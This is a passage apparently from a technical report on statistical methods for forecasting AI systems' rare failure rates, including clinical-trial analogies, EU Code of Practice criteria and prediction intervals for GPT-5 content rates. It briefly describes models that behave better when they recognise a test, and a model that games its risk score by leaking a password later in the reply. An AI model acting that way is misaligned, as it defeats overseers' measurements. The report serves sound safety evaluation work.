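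No prior is needed to bound the chance that a system gets through a test of *n* uses without a failure and then fails at least once in the next *n*. If q is the chance of getting through *n* uses without a failure, the chance of both events is q(1 − q), which can't exceed 25%. Someone who forecast "no failures" after every clean test, and made no forecast otherwise, would therefore be wrong in at most a quarter of all test programmes in the long run. That total includes programmes whose tests found failures, so this fraction is not the chance of a failure given a clean result.

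A developer with a record of past systems can use their failure rates to build a better-founded prior. Without such a record, an assessor can report the answers under several priors or look for the prior that gives the worst answer.

### The worst prior that fits the assessor's beliefs

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, take the second approach for safety-critical software, such as the protection system of a nuclear plant. The assessor specifies only how probable it is that the failure rate lies in each of a few ranges, rather than a full prior. Many priors fit these probabilities, and the method finds the one that gives the lowest probability of no failure in the next *m* uses, given the test results.

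Under the uniform prior, 4,602 clean tests justify 99% confidence that the next 46 uses will be free of failures, 90% for the next 500, or 82% for the next 1,000. Salako and Muhammad kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior assigns to three ranges of failure rate: up to 1 in a million, from there to a second boundary, and above that boundary. With the second boundary at 1 in 10,000, the worst case consistent with those probabilities required 46,861 clean tests for the 99% claim and 51,882 for the 82% claim. Across the boundaries they tried, the requirement ranged from about 39,000 to 52,000 tests, roughly ten times as many as under the full uniform prior.

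The reason is that the worst prior can put all of a range's probability on the single failure rate that most weakens the claim. The uniform prior places 99.99% of its probability above 1 in 10,000 but spreads it evenly up to 100%, and clean tests quickly rule out most of those rates. For the claim about 46 uses, the worst prior puts the same 99.99% on a single rate of about 1 in 4,200. A higher rate would be less consistent with the clean tests, and a lower one would make a failure in the next 46 uses less likely.

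The worst-case probability of surviving the next *m* uses is zero when the assessor has specified only two ranges for the failure rate and the tests have found even one failure, no matter how many successes they also found. The lower range may contain only a rate of zero, which the failure rules out, and the upper range allows rates arbitrarily close to 100%. Salako and Muhammad reject the complaint that this is too conservative, because the assessor has stated no belief that rules it out. A non-zero answer requires at least three ranges and good grounds for the probabilities assigned to them.

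The tenfold difference shows an AI developer how much a reassuring number depends on the shape of the prior. The calculation still assumes that uses are independent, and the authors note that small departures from independence can significantly change conservative results.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Counting failures doesn't distinguish a prompt that almost produced one from a prompt that never would, but sampling many replies to each prompt can. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested the model Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. It answered 1.6% of them harmfully when they took only its most predictable reply to each, but 74% at least once when they sampled 10,000 replies to each.

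Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such near misses to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test. They proceed in four steps:

1. For each test prompt, estimate the probability p that the model's output is a failure, either by repeated sampling or from the probabilities the model assigns to its words.
2. Convert p to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out very small probabilities.
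3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that reach it.
4. Extend the line to the share that matters in deployment, such as 1 prompt in 100,000.

The line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, their distribution approaches one of three forms. If that form is the Gumbel, as assumed here, the relation is a straight line, and −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose that 1 test prompt in 100 has a failure probability of at least 1 in a million, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 1 in 10,000. Then −log p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of two thirds. Two more such steps bring it to 4.1, so the riskiest of 100,000 prompts should fail about once in 60 attempts. The analyst can also use the fitted line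 and the measured probabilities to calculate the chance of at least one failure in the whole deployment.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the risk from the riskiest prompt among 10,000 to 90,000, measuring risk as the probability of one specific harmful output. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. Some misses were much larger, so the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the top ten.

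These are single figures without intervals, and the authors list uncertainty estimates as something still to add. They also assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same source, but attackers adapt their prompts. Their simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, and real deployments can be far larger.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) breaks the forecast's error into parts. Noise from using only a few top scores pushes the forecast slightly too high on average. Curvature, where the highest scores don't follow a straight line, can push it either way. The most dangerous error arises when deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the test happened to miss, because the line then describes only the ordinary prompts and the forecast can be far too low. For all eleven models tested on real user prompts marked as toxic,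 the method under-predicted the highest risk that a reply would begin with an offensive word.

Schwarzer and Niekum change the model to make its failures easier to forecast, because no forecaster can recover information that the test prompts don't contain. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small "test" and a large "deployment", forecast one from the other, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. This cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 on new passwords in a game where a language model had to protect a password, and by a factor of 14 in a simulated maze with rare traps. A version that changes the model as little as possible cut it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts.

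Training of this kind can raise the risk of failure, so the method includes a safeguard that blocks direct adjustments that would raise a prompt's risk score. In an experiment without this safeguard, and with the same split kept throughout, the forecast became more accurate, but the highest probability of leaking a password on new prompts rose from about 11% to over 50%. The trained models had at most 8 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were artificial.

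A model can also learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in the reply than the score covers. The authors therefore sampled 8,064 longer replies from a model with 4 billion parameters. The model leaked the password in 388 of them before training and in none afterwards. If those samples were independent, the rule of three would put the trained model's leak rate on such prompts below about 0.04%.

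## Deciding which past systems count as evidence about a new one

Before computing an interval for an untested system, a forecaster has to choose which past systems to base it on. Suppose a company is about to release a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands for its user. The company's own systems typically fail in 0.1% of uses, while coding agents across the industry typically fail in 1%. Both figures may be accurate, but they lead to forecasts that differ by a factor of ten.

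### The reference class problem

Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. John Venn wrote in 1866 that every event has countless properties, so it belongs to countless classes and may have a different frequency in each. Hans Reichenbach later proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Here, that would be the company's own coding agents, if it has released enough of them. If it hasn't, the rule doesn't determine which of the other two classes to use, because neither contains the other.

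Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate the difficulty with a puzzle about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid. Ten of the 1,000 are Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% judging by the whole crowd, 10% judging by the Scouts and 33% judging by the Canadians. The narrowest class contains nobody but Alfred. (By accident, the numbers give the answer away. Without Alfred, the nine Scouts and two Canadians would make 11 payers, so he must have paid.)

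Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that every interpretation of probability faces this problem. Even a Bayesian has to decide which facts about Alfred the probability should depend on. Hájek proposed treating probabilities as relative to a class from the start, so that the 10% and the 33% no longer contradict each other, but someone who has to bet on Alfred still needs to pick one.

The problem is easier for people who make many predictions. Roth and Tolbert consider two models that predict which patients will return to hospital and disagree about a large share of them. An analyst can take the patients to whom the first model gives a clearly higher probability than the second does, and count how many returned. At least one model must be wrong about that group on average, and the analyst can correct it. A company could do this for single replies, because a chatbot produces millions. But the company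 releases only a few systems a year, and one new system's failure rate isn't enough to show which class of past systems gives better forecasts.

### Exchangeability after adjustment

*The Role of Exchangeability in Inference* (Lindley and Novick, 1981) describes inference as the step from a population to a new individual and names exchangeability as one way to justify that step. There is usually some reason to expect a new AI system's failure rate to differ from those of past systems. For example, a coding agent may be able to delete files, which a plain chatbot can't do.

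*Conditional exchangeability* is easier to satisfy. According to *Summarising salient information on historical controls* (Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues, 2020), clinical studies are conditionally exchangeable if they amount to a random sample from a population of studies once the analyst has accounted for differences between their patients. With AI systems, an analyst could estimate how much higher the log failure rates of coding agents usually are, subtract that amount from each coding agent's log rate, and ask whether the remaining differences between systems are exchangeable.

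In 1972 the statistician Oscar Kempthorne questioned whether exchangeability was realistic at all. *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling a thanksgiving themed post* (2022) quotes his objection to using it for schools because records show that schools "differ widely". Schools can differ widely and still be treated as exchangeable, but Kempthorne's objection holds when the records show which schools do worse. The analyst then has to adjust for whatever sets those schools apart.

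Adjusting for differences between systems partly restates the reference class problem, because choosing what to adjust for is much like choosing a class. But it lets people debate separately whether each difference, such as a longer running time, would raise the failure rate. The analyst can also keep the chatbots in the data, since they can still help to estimate the spread after adjustment.

Adjustment works only for differences that someone has thought of and measured. In a medical example from *NP-LEAP* (2026), the 104 patients in a current study differed in age, sex and height from the 343 in a historical one. Matching 104 of the historical patients to the current ones substantially reduced those differences, but the survival curves of the two control groups still appeared to differ in the first year. *Management of trials in the development of cancer chemotherapy* (1978) repeats a warning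 by the statistician Marvin Schneiderman that using past patients almost assumes complete knowledge of what determines their responses. AI developers can't predict a model's behaviour from its training recipe, and they know even less about what determines failure rates.

### Narrow classes and broad ones

A narrow class contains systems more like the new one, but fewer of them, and the prediction formula multiplies *s* by a larger number when *k* is small. The table shows the effect for a between-system spread of 0.5.

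| Past systems in the class | Multiplier of *s* | 95% prediction interval: typical rate divided and multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.6 | 2,400 |
| 3 | 4.97 | 12 |
| 4 | 3.56 | 5.9 |
| 6 | 2.78 | 4.0 |
| 12 | 2.29 | 3.1 |
| 30 | 2.08 | 2.8 |

Adding past systems helps most when there are only a few. Going from three systems to twelve narrows the prediction interval unless the spread of their failure rates more than doubles. Going from twelve to thirty narrows it only if the spread grows by less than about 10%, and a class broad enough to include thirty systems will often include some with quite different uses.

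A small class can also look more uniform than it is. If a class has a true spread of 0.5, three systems drawn from it have a 22% chance of having a measured spread below 0.25. An analyst who tries several classes and keeps the one with the narrowest interval will tend to pick such flukes, and the interval's coverage will fall below 95%. The analyst should therefore choose the class before computing anything. If two classes are equally defensible, as with Alfred, reporting both intervals is more honest.

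### Pocock's conditions for clinical trials

A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to the new treatment or to a control group, which usually receives the standard treatment. Researchers who are short of patients sometimes add *historical controls*, patients from earlier studies. In 1976 the statistician Stuart Pocock set six conditions for doing so, which Hatswell and colleagues reproduce. *Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials* (Weru, Calderazzo and colleagues, 2026) reports how many of 23 trials that borrowed outside data had checked each condition. The last column of the table lists a suggested counterpart for AI systems.

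| Pocock's condition for the historical controls | Trials that checked it, out of 23 | Counterpart for past AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| They received the same, precisely defined standard treatment | 17 | Same kind of model, tools and safeguards |
| They took part in a recent study with the same entry requirements | 4 | Recent release, open to the same users |
| Researchers evaluated the treatment in the same way | 15 | Same failure definition and grader |
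| Their important characteristics had a similar distribution | 7 | Similar mix of requests |
| The same organisation and largely the same investigators ran the study | 0 | Same developer and testing team |
| Nothing else suggests that the results would differ | 1 | No other reason to expect a different rate |

Five of the 23 trials described no check, though some researchers may have checked more than they reported. Pocock's sixth condition comes closest to exchangeability. His example is a new study that recruits patients faster than the old one did, which may mean that the earlier investigators were less enthusiastic and selected their patients differently. Similarly, an AI system that gains users much faster than its predecessors may be attracting different people.

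The precedent fits AI systems imperfectly. Historical controls stand in for patients on the standard treatment, which stays the same across trials. Hatswell and colleagues explain that researchers concentrate on controls partly because the new treatment may change from one trial to the next. A new AI system corresponds to the new treatment, so Pocock's first condition can hold only approximately when a developer forecasts the system's failure rate. It holds best for a minor update to an existing system.

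Regulators have nevertheless accepted past records as evidence. *The Use of External Controls in FDA Regulatory Decision Making* (Jahanshahi, Gregg and colleagues, 2021) identifies 45 products, in selected fields outside cancer, that the US drug regulator approved between 2000 and 2019 with the help of controls from outside the trial. Many treated rare and serious diseases. The regulator recognises such controls for diseases with high and predictable mortality, among others. The reason, according to Peto and Pike in *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation*, is that an imperfect comparison may be enough to reveal a new treatment that cures almost everyone who would previously have died. Similarly, a rough record can support a decision about an AI system if every past failure rate was a hundredth of the acceptable ceiling, but it is much less useful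 if past rates lie on both sides of that ceiling.

### Comparing the new system with the record

The comparison should start with how people measured the failures. *A roadmap to using historical controls in clinical trials* describes how, when diagnosis becomes more sensitive, patients assigned to a given stage of a disease can be less ill, on average, than earlier patients assigned to the same stage. Similarly, a more sensitive grader of AI systems flags milder cases, so the recorded failure rate rises even if the systems behave as before.

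Developers can often correct a mismatch between the tests of an old AI system and a new one. If the old model still exists, testers can run it on the new prompts, with its old settings, and apply the new grader. If only its saved outputs remain, they can at least regrade those. Either step makes the definition of failure and the grader match. Users, tools and safeguards need a separate check, because the same model may fail more often with different users or with a filter removed.

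The next step is to list what has changed in the new system and ask of each change whether it plausibly moves the failure rate, and in which direction. For the coding agent, with "deletes a file the user wanted to keep" as the failure, the list might look like this:

| Change | Plausible effect on the rate | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model, same training method | Could go either way, as with earlier releases | Keep the class |
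| New training method that rewards finished tasks | Probably up, by an unknown amount | Use only past systems that went through a similar change, or treat the forecast as too low |
| Works alone for hours rather than minutes | Up, because each use includes more actions | Compare failures per action |
| Access to a company's live databases | Up, and creates failures without precedent | Refuse the class for database failures |
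| Asks before deleting anything | Down | Keep the class for an upper limit only |

The third row can be handled largely by arithmetic. If the agent takes ten times as many actions per use, and each one is as risky as before, a failure rate of 0.1% per use becomes almost 1%. In the last row, the past record can remain useful even though exchangeability fails. If every known difference lowers the failure rate, the upper prediction limit from the past systems is, if anything, too high, and an approver cares mainly about that limit.

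### Trends over releases

If failure rates rise or fall steadily from one release to the next, they are not exchangeable, because their order helps predict the next rate. Suppose eight successive agents had 80, 95, 60, 62, 41, 48, 30 and 33 failures per 100,000 uses. The ordinary formula ignores the order and gives a 95% prediction interval of about 19 to 146 for the ninth, although the last four rates were all below 50.

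The remedy is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the rates, extend it to the new release, and treat the deviations from the line as exchangeable. The interval becomes

prediction ± t · s · √(1 + 1/k + (x₀ − x̄)²/Σ(x − x̄)²)

where *x* is the release number, x̄ is its average, x₀ is the number of the new release, and *s* is now the standard deviation around the line. The multiplier *t* has k − 2 degrees of freedom, because the data have to supply a slope as well as an average. The last term under the root reflects the uncertainty about the slope, which matters more the further the forecast lies from the middle of the record.

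In the example, the line falls by about 14% per release and predicts 26 failures per 100,000 for the ninth agent, with an interval of 16 to 43. The regression interval would be 24% wider than the ordinary one if *s* were the same, but here it is narrower because the line explains most of the differences between the agents, which reduces *s* from 0.41 to 0.16.

A short record seldom justifies a regression. With four systems, the multiplier of *s* is 6.8, compared with 3.6 for the ordinary formula, so the regression narrows the interval only if the spread around the line is roughly half the spread around the mean, or less. An apparent trend can also be chance, since three exchangeable rates steadily rise or fall one time in three, and four do so one time in twelve. The regression formula also assumes that the trend continues, and no one could tell from the eight rates that the developer had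 just dropped the practice that was reducing failures.

### Systems missing from the record

Developers don't release everything they build. Suppose a company withdraws every candidate whose failure rate exceeds a ceiling, and about three in ten candidates do. The record of released systems then contains none above the ceiling, however long it grows. Someone forecasting from that record would expect the next candidate to pass, but it has about a 30% chance of exceeding the ceiling. If the logarithms of all candidates' failure rates follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is also about 30% smaller among released systems than among all candidates.

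The class should include withdrawn systems if the new candidate has not yet gone through the company's own tests, but if it has already passed the same tests, the released systems are the right comparison. Hatswell and colleagues describe a similar problem in medicine. Some studies admit patients only after a period without their previous treatment, so anyone who dies during that period never appears in the results. An AI system that its developer pulls after two days can be missing from the record in the same way, because nobody monitored it long enough to report a failure rate.

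### When to refuse a class

Hatswell and colleagues would not combine the data when the definitions of the outcome can't be reconciled, or when the patient populations overlap so little that no adjustment could work. They accept simple pooling, which treats all the patients as if they had been in one study, only when differences between the studies can virtually be ruled out, and most records fall between these two extremes.

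An analyst should also reject a reference class of AI systems that had no opportunity to fail in the relevant way. For example, a thousand chatbots without database access will have deleted no databases. An interval calculated from those zeros would be narrow, but it would tell the analyst nothing about an agent that has database access.

A past system can count as evidence about a new one for some failures or users but not others. *RADISH* (2026) says that in clinical trials, past patients may be highly informative about some subgroups and misleading about others. The coding agent's record might support a forecast of how often it writes insecure code but not of how often it damages a database. The forecast might also be accurate for professional programmers but not for beginners.

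A class of past systems that is too doubtful to support an interval can still serve as a check on surprising results. Peto and Pike thought this was the most valuable use of past series of patients. If the control group in a new trial does much worse than earlier patients, they argue, an apparent benefit of the treatment is probably an accident. Likewise, if a new AI system's tests show a tenth of any predecessor's failure rate, testers should look for a broken grader or unusually easy prompts before they credit the system.

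### Whether a new generation is too different

The best argument for using the record is that every system in it was once new. If a class spans several generations, its between-system spread includes the effects of larger models and new training methods. Anyone who uses the interval is then assuming that the next change will be of the same kind and size as the earlier ones, not that the next system will resemble the last one.

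Some evidence from AI systems supports this. The GPT-5 rates that Williams and colleagues tracked typically varied less between successive models than within one deployment, and Qiu could predict the effect of related tasks from only a few earlier systems. Neither result involves a very different kind of system. A developer who ignores the record also needs some other prior. A uniform prior, for example, makes a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 very unlikely, which is a much less plausible assumption than exchangeability if the developer's last ten systems all had rates below that.

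The argument against relying on past systems is that developers deliberately change what determines failures, and that some failures require abilities the earlier systems lacked. A record of models that couldn't find software flaws is not evidence of how often a model that can find them will misuse them. The spread in the record can't include a kind of surprise that hasn't happened yet, though supporters of using the record could reply that it does include past surprises.

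Measured failure rates may also stop being comparable across systems. A model that recognises a test can behave better in it than in real use. If newer models do this more often, failure rates in tests will fall even if the real rates stay the same. Rates from real use are less vulnerable to this problem, so it is better to build the record of past systems from monitored deployments where possible. Relying only on the new system's tests would not avoid the problem, since they have the same weakness.

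The objection is therefore a good reason not to use past systems' record to predict failures that depend on new abilities or new access. It is much weaker for hateful replies or wrong medicine doses, which earlier chatbots had many chances to produce. A developer who ignores the record for those failures gives up the main evidence available before testing begins.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU

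A voluntary European code lets developers rely on an earlier model in some circumstances. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dates the code to July 2025 and lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. The code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models and covers *systemic risks*, such as help with biological weapons or the loss of human control over a model.

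Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out the criteria in two stages, and a developer has to apply them separately to each systemic risk. The earlier model must first qualify as a "safe reference model":

- It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
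- The developer has sufficient insight into its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The chapter assumes this for a developer's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model is then "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three more criteria:

- After identifying the risks, the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
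- On relevant, up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks, all its scores are equal to or below those of the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
- No known difference between the models could reasonably be expected to increase the risk materially, and there are no other reasonable grounds to think it has increased.

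A model that qualifies doesn't need evaluation by independent outside experts before release, and the developer doesn't have to give such experts free access to it afterwards. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly safety report updates otherwise required for the most capable models. The developer must still carry out its own risk assessment, although it can reuse earlier parts that remain appropriate, and must justify the comparison in its report. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

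The third criterion resembles exchangeability, but it concerns only reasons to expect a higher risk, not a lower one. This suits a release decision and would allow for the coding agent that asks before deleting.

Together, the criteria do not establish exchangeability. The benchmarks mostly measure capability, which is relevant to whether a model can help with weapons but can mislead about accidents, since a less capable coding agent may delete the wrong files more often. Comparing a new model with a single reference model also gives no estimate of the between-system spread. Even if the two models' failure rates were exchangeable, the new model's rate would have an even chance of being higher. With a spread of 0.5, it would be more than double the reference model's rate about one time in six.

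Samwald and colleagues require a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty about the reference model and for measurement error, but they don't say how to calculate it. A developer with records of several past models could base the margin on the spread among them, which would bring the requirement closer to a prediction interval.

The limit on benchmark scores excludes any new model that is clearly more capable than its predecessors on the relevant benchmarks. The exemption will therefore mostly help smaller or cheaper models and modest updates. If a developer allowed minor gains at each release and then used the newest model as the next reference, the latest model could still differ considerably from the first. The chapter does not expressly forbid this, but a developer can avoid the problem by always comparing new models with the original.

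### Thresholds for a new assessment

Developers also decide when an earlier assessment of a model still stands. The EU chapter requires signatories to define trigger points for lighter evaluations, for example by time, training compute or the number of users with access. It lists grounds for updating a model's safety report, including further training, new tools, more computing power at the time of use, changes in how people use the model, and serious incidents or near misses involving a similar model. A developer that deliberately makes such a change must finish updating the report before releasing the change.

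Some companies have published numerical triggers for new evaluations. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a new comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, or after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for evaluations at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Both companies have since revised these documents.

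Triggers of this kind imply that smaller changes are unlikely to affect the risk much. Developers can test that assumption on the failures they already count by checking whether failure rates differ less between systems on the same side of a threshold than between systems on opposite sides. They would also need triggers for changes that require no training compute, such as giving a coding agent access to a live database, which a developer can do in an afternoon.

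## Computing an interval for a system that has not been tested

Once a forecaster has settled on a reference class, the rest is arithmetic, but with only a few past systems the answer depends heavily on how the forecaster estimates the spread between them. The rates of hateful content that Williams and colleagues published in July 2026 make a good example, because we know what happened next. Imagine it is early March 2026, just before OpenAI released GPT-5.4. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had produced 11.4, 38.0 and 17.8 hateful replies per 100,000, in samples of about 200,000 replies each. Suppose that these three models form a fair reference class and that the forecaster has no test results for GPT-5.4. (OpenAI's researchers also forecast its rates by running it on old conversations.)

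### Three intervals from the same replies

One shortcut is to pool the replies from the three samples, which together contain about 134 hateful replies in 600,000, or 22.4 per 100,000. The exact method then gives a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 26 per 100,000.

The two formulas given at the start use the three log rates instead. The mean of the log rates corresponds to 19.8 per 100,000, their standard deviation *s* is 0.61, and the multiplier *t* for three systems is 4.30. The confidence interval for the typical rate runs from about 4 to 90 per 100,000, and the prediction interval for the next system's rate runs from about 1 to 407 per 100,000.

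GPT-5.4's measured rate was 39.0, far outside the pooled interval. A forecaster could have seen the problem in advance, because none of the three past models has a measured rate between 19 and 26 either. Pooling treats the 600,000 replies as if one system wrote them all, so the calculation leaves out the variation between systems. Grading more replies would only narrow the interval around a rate that no single model has.

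The prediction interval contained 39.0, but it is so wide that it is little help. A developer whose limit is 100 hateful replies per 100,000 learns only that the next model's rate might be far below or far above that limit. Most of the width comes from having three past systems rather than thirty.

### The random-effects model, step by step

The simple formula treats each past rate as known exactly. A random-effects model allows for sampling error as well. It describes the measured log rate *x* of each past system in two layers:

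x = θ + sampling error, with variance σ²

θ = μ + the system's own deviation, with variance τ²

Here θ is the system's true log failure rate, and μ is the average true log failure rate across the class. The usual model assumes that the true log rates are normally distributed around μ and that each tested system's measured log rate is normally distributed around its true value.

For rates near 50% or above, analysts use the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), instead of the logarithm, so that the limits can't exceed 100%. For rates well below 1%, the two are almost identical. Neither is defined when a system has no failures. Williams and colleagues avoid this problem by adding half a failure to each count before comparing rates as ratios.

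Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, proposed a prediction interval for this model that has become the standard one in medicine. For hateful content, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Find the sampling variance of each log rate. For rare failures it is about 1 divided by the number of failures, because a count of *y* varies by about √y, which is a share 1/√y of the count. The three models had about 23, 76 and 36 hateful replies, so the variances are 0.044, 0.013 and 0.028.
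2. Estimate τ². The variance of the three log rates, 0.371, includes sampling error. Subtracting the average sampling variance of 0.028 leaves 0.342, so τ is about 0.58. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the estimate is zero.
3. Average the log rates, giving each system a weight of 1/(σ² + τ²), so that poorly measured systems count for less. The result corresponds to 20.1 per 100,000. Its standard error, SE, is 1 divided by the square root of the summed weights, or 0.35.
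4. Compute the interval: mean ± t · √(τ² + SE²).

We add the two variances for the same reason as in the simple formula. With τ² = 0.342 and SE² = 0.123, the square root of their sum is 0.68.

Subtracting an average is one of many ways to estimate τ². Software usually offers more elaborate estimators, but Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) found in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* that two of the most common gave almost identical prediction intervals.

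### How many degrees of freedom

The remaining choice is the multiplier *t*, which matters more than anything else in the calculation when there are three systems. If the forecaster knew τ, *t* would be 1.96, from the normal distribution. Because τ is estimated, *t* should be larger, but statisticians disagree about how much.

| Multiplier | Value for three systems | 95% prediction interval, hateful replies per 100,000 |
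|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 1.96 | 5.3 to 77 |
| t with k − 1 degrees of freedom | 4.30 | 1.1 to 378 |
| t with k − 2 degrees of freedom | 12.71 | 0.003 to 117,000 |

The upper limit in the last row is more than 100,000 hateful replies per 100,000, which is impossible. Computing the interval on the logit scale would give an upper limit of 54% of all replies, which is possible but no more useful.

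Higgins and colleagues chose k − 2 degrees of freedom for the *t* distribution. Earlier work on the confidence interval for the average had suggested k − 4, k − 2 and k − 1, and they took the middle value as a compromise that still works with three studies. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* calls the change from the normal distribution to this *t* distribution ad hoc, and Mátrai and colleagues see no convincing theoretical basis for it. At least one widely used software package still defaults to the normal distribution.

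Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) use k − 1 degrees of freedom in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, in line with more recent advice from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. If the estimated τ² is zero, meaning no estimated differences between systems, the prediction interval should equal the confidence interval for the average, but it does so only if both use the same degrees of freedom.

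Another argument for k − 1 applies to AI systems. When the past rates are known almost exactly and follow a bell curve on the log scale, k − 1 can be proved to give exactly 95% coverage. A developer with hundreds of thousands of graded replies per model often comes close to meeting these conditions for the more common failures. The choice also matters less as the number of past systems grows. With ten systems, the multiplier is 2.26 using k − 1 and 2.31 using k − 2.

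### The same calculation for nine types of failure

Williams and colleagues list rates for nine types of disallowed content. For each type, the table gives the pooled interval and the interval from the simple prediction formula, both calculated from only the first three models. All figures are per 100,000 replies.

| Type of content | GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 | Pooled 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval | GPT-5.4 |
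|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 | 0.4 to 2.2 | 0.0003 to 1,100 | 4.6 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4, 9.4, 7.2 | 4.5 to 8.7 | 0.15 to 199 | 12.3 |
| Hate | 11.4, 38.0, 17.8 | 19 to 26 | 1.0 to 407 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 32.0, 70.4, 56.0 | 47 to 59 | 6.7 to 376 | 63.4 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2, 19.7, 24.9 | 23 to 31 | 6.1 to 110 | 15.9 |
| Graphic violence | 7.7, 11.3, 11.4 | 7.8 to 13.1 | 3.3 to 30 | 13.7 |
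| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0, 23.6, 13.2 | 19 to 27 | 2.4 to 186 | 11.4 |
| Other sexual content | 69.4, 53.0, 88.7 | 64 to 77 | 19 to 248 | 110.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.6, 5.5, 5.0 | 3.6 to 7.5 | 4.0 to 7.3 | 3.7 |

The pooled interval contains GPT-5.4's rate for one type out of nine, self-harm, and only just. The Wilson method would put the lower limit at 3.8 and miss that one too. The prediction interval contains the rate for eight types and misses it only for self-harm. (The sample sizes are approximate. One failure in 200,000 replies would be a rate of 0.5, so GPT-5's 0.1 for extremism must come from a different number of replies or from some adjustment.)

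Eight out of nine is weak evidence that the method works, even though it is close to 95%. The nine rates all belong to one model, with one training process and one population of users, and the same model graded the replies for every type. Whatever made GPT-5.4 produce more hateful content may also have made it produce more sexual content. Five of the nine rates rose between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, four of them at least 1.5-fold, as one would expect if a single change in the model moved several rates together. The nine results therefore provide less evidence than nine independent trials would, and perhaps not much more than one would. Most of the intervals are also so wide that a miss would have been very surprising.

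### Why self-harm went wrong

The three past rates for self-harm were 5.6, 5.5 and 5.0, so *s* is only 0.06 and the prediction interval is narrower than the pooled confidence interval. This should make a forecaster suspicious, because a forecast for a new system can't be more certain than the estimate of the old systems' average.

The three rates are similar largely by luck. They correspond to about 11, 11 and 10 failures, which is the most even way to split 32 failures among three models. Even if the models had exactly the same true rate, a split this even would occur only about 7% of the time. Sampling error alone would give the log rates a variance of about 0.09, but their observed variance is 0.004.

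The random-effects calculation accounts for this. The estimate of τ² is zero, but SE² is still 0.031 because 32 failures are too few to estimate the average precisely. The prediction interval becomes 2.5 to 11 per 100,000 with k − 1 degrees of freedom and 0.6 to 50 with k − 2, and both intervals contain 3.7. For each of the other eight types, the full calculation with k − 1 gives an interval that contains GPT-5.4's rate.

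The repaired interval is still not entirely trustworthy, because the systems can differ even when the estimated spread between them is zero. If the true spread were as large as the sampling error, three systems would still give an estimate of zero 39% of the time. The estimate was zero for two of the nine types, self-harm and graphic violence. In both cases the interval with k − 1 is the same as the confidence interval for the average, so it covers the next system only if uncertainty about the average happens to make it wide enough.

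### Coverage with few past systems

Like Noma and Schwarzer, Partlett and Riley (2016) used simulation to measure the coverage of the k − 2 interval. Their paper, *Random effects meta‐analysis*, used 10,000 artificial sets of studies for each scenario. The table gives the coverage in per cent for studies of equal size. A ratio of 10 in the first column means that the variance between studies is ten times each study's sampling variance.

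| τ²/σ² | 3 studies | 5 studies | 7 studies | 10 studies | 100 studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.6 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 94.6 | 94.6 |
| 1 | 100 | 92.8 | 89.0 | 88.3 | 94.9 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 95.0 | 89.6 | 87.2 | 94.5 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 99.2 | 96.8 | 93.9 | 91.5 |

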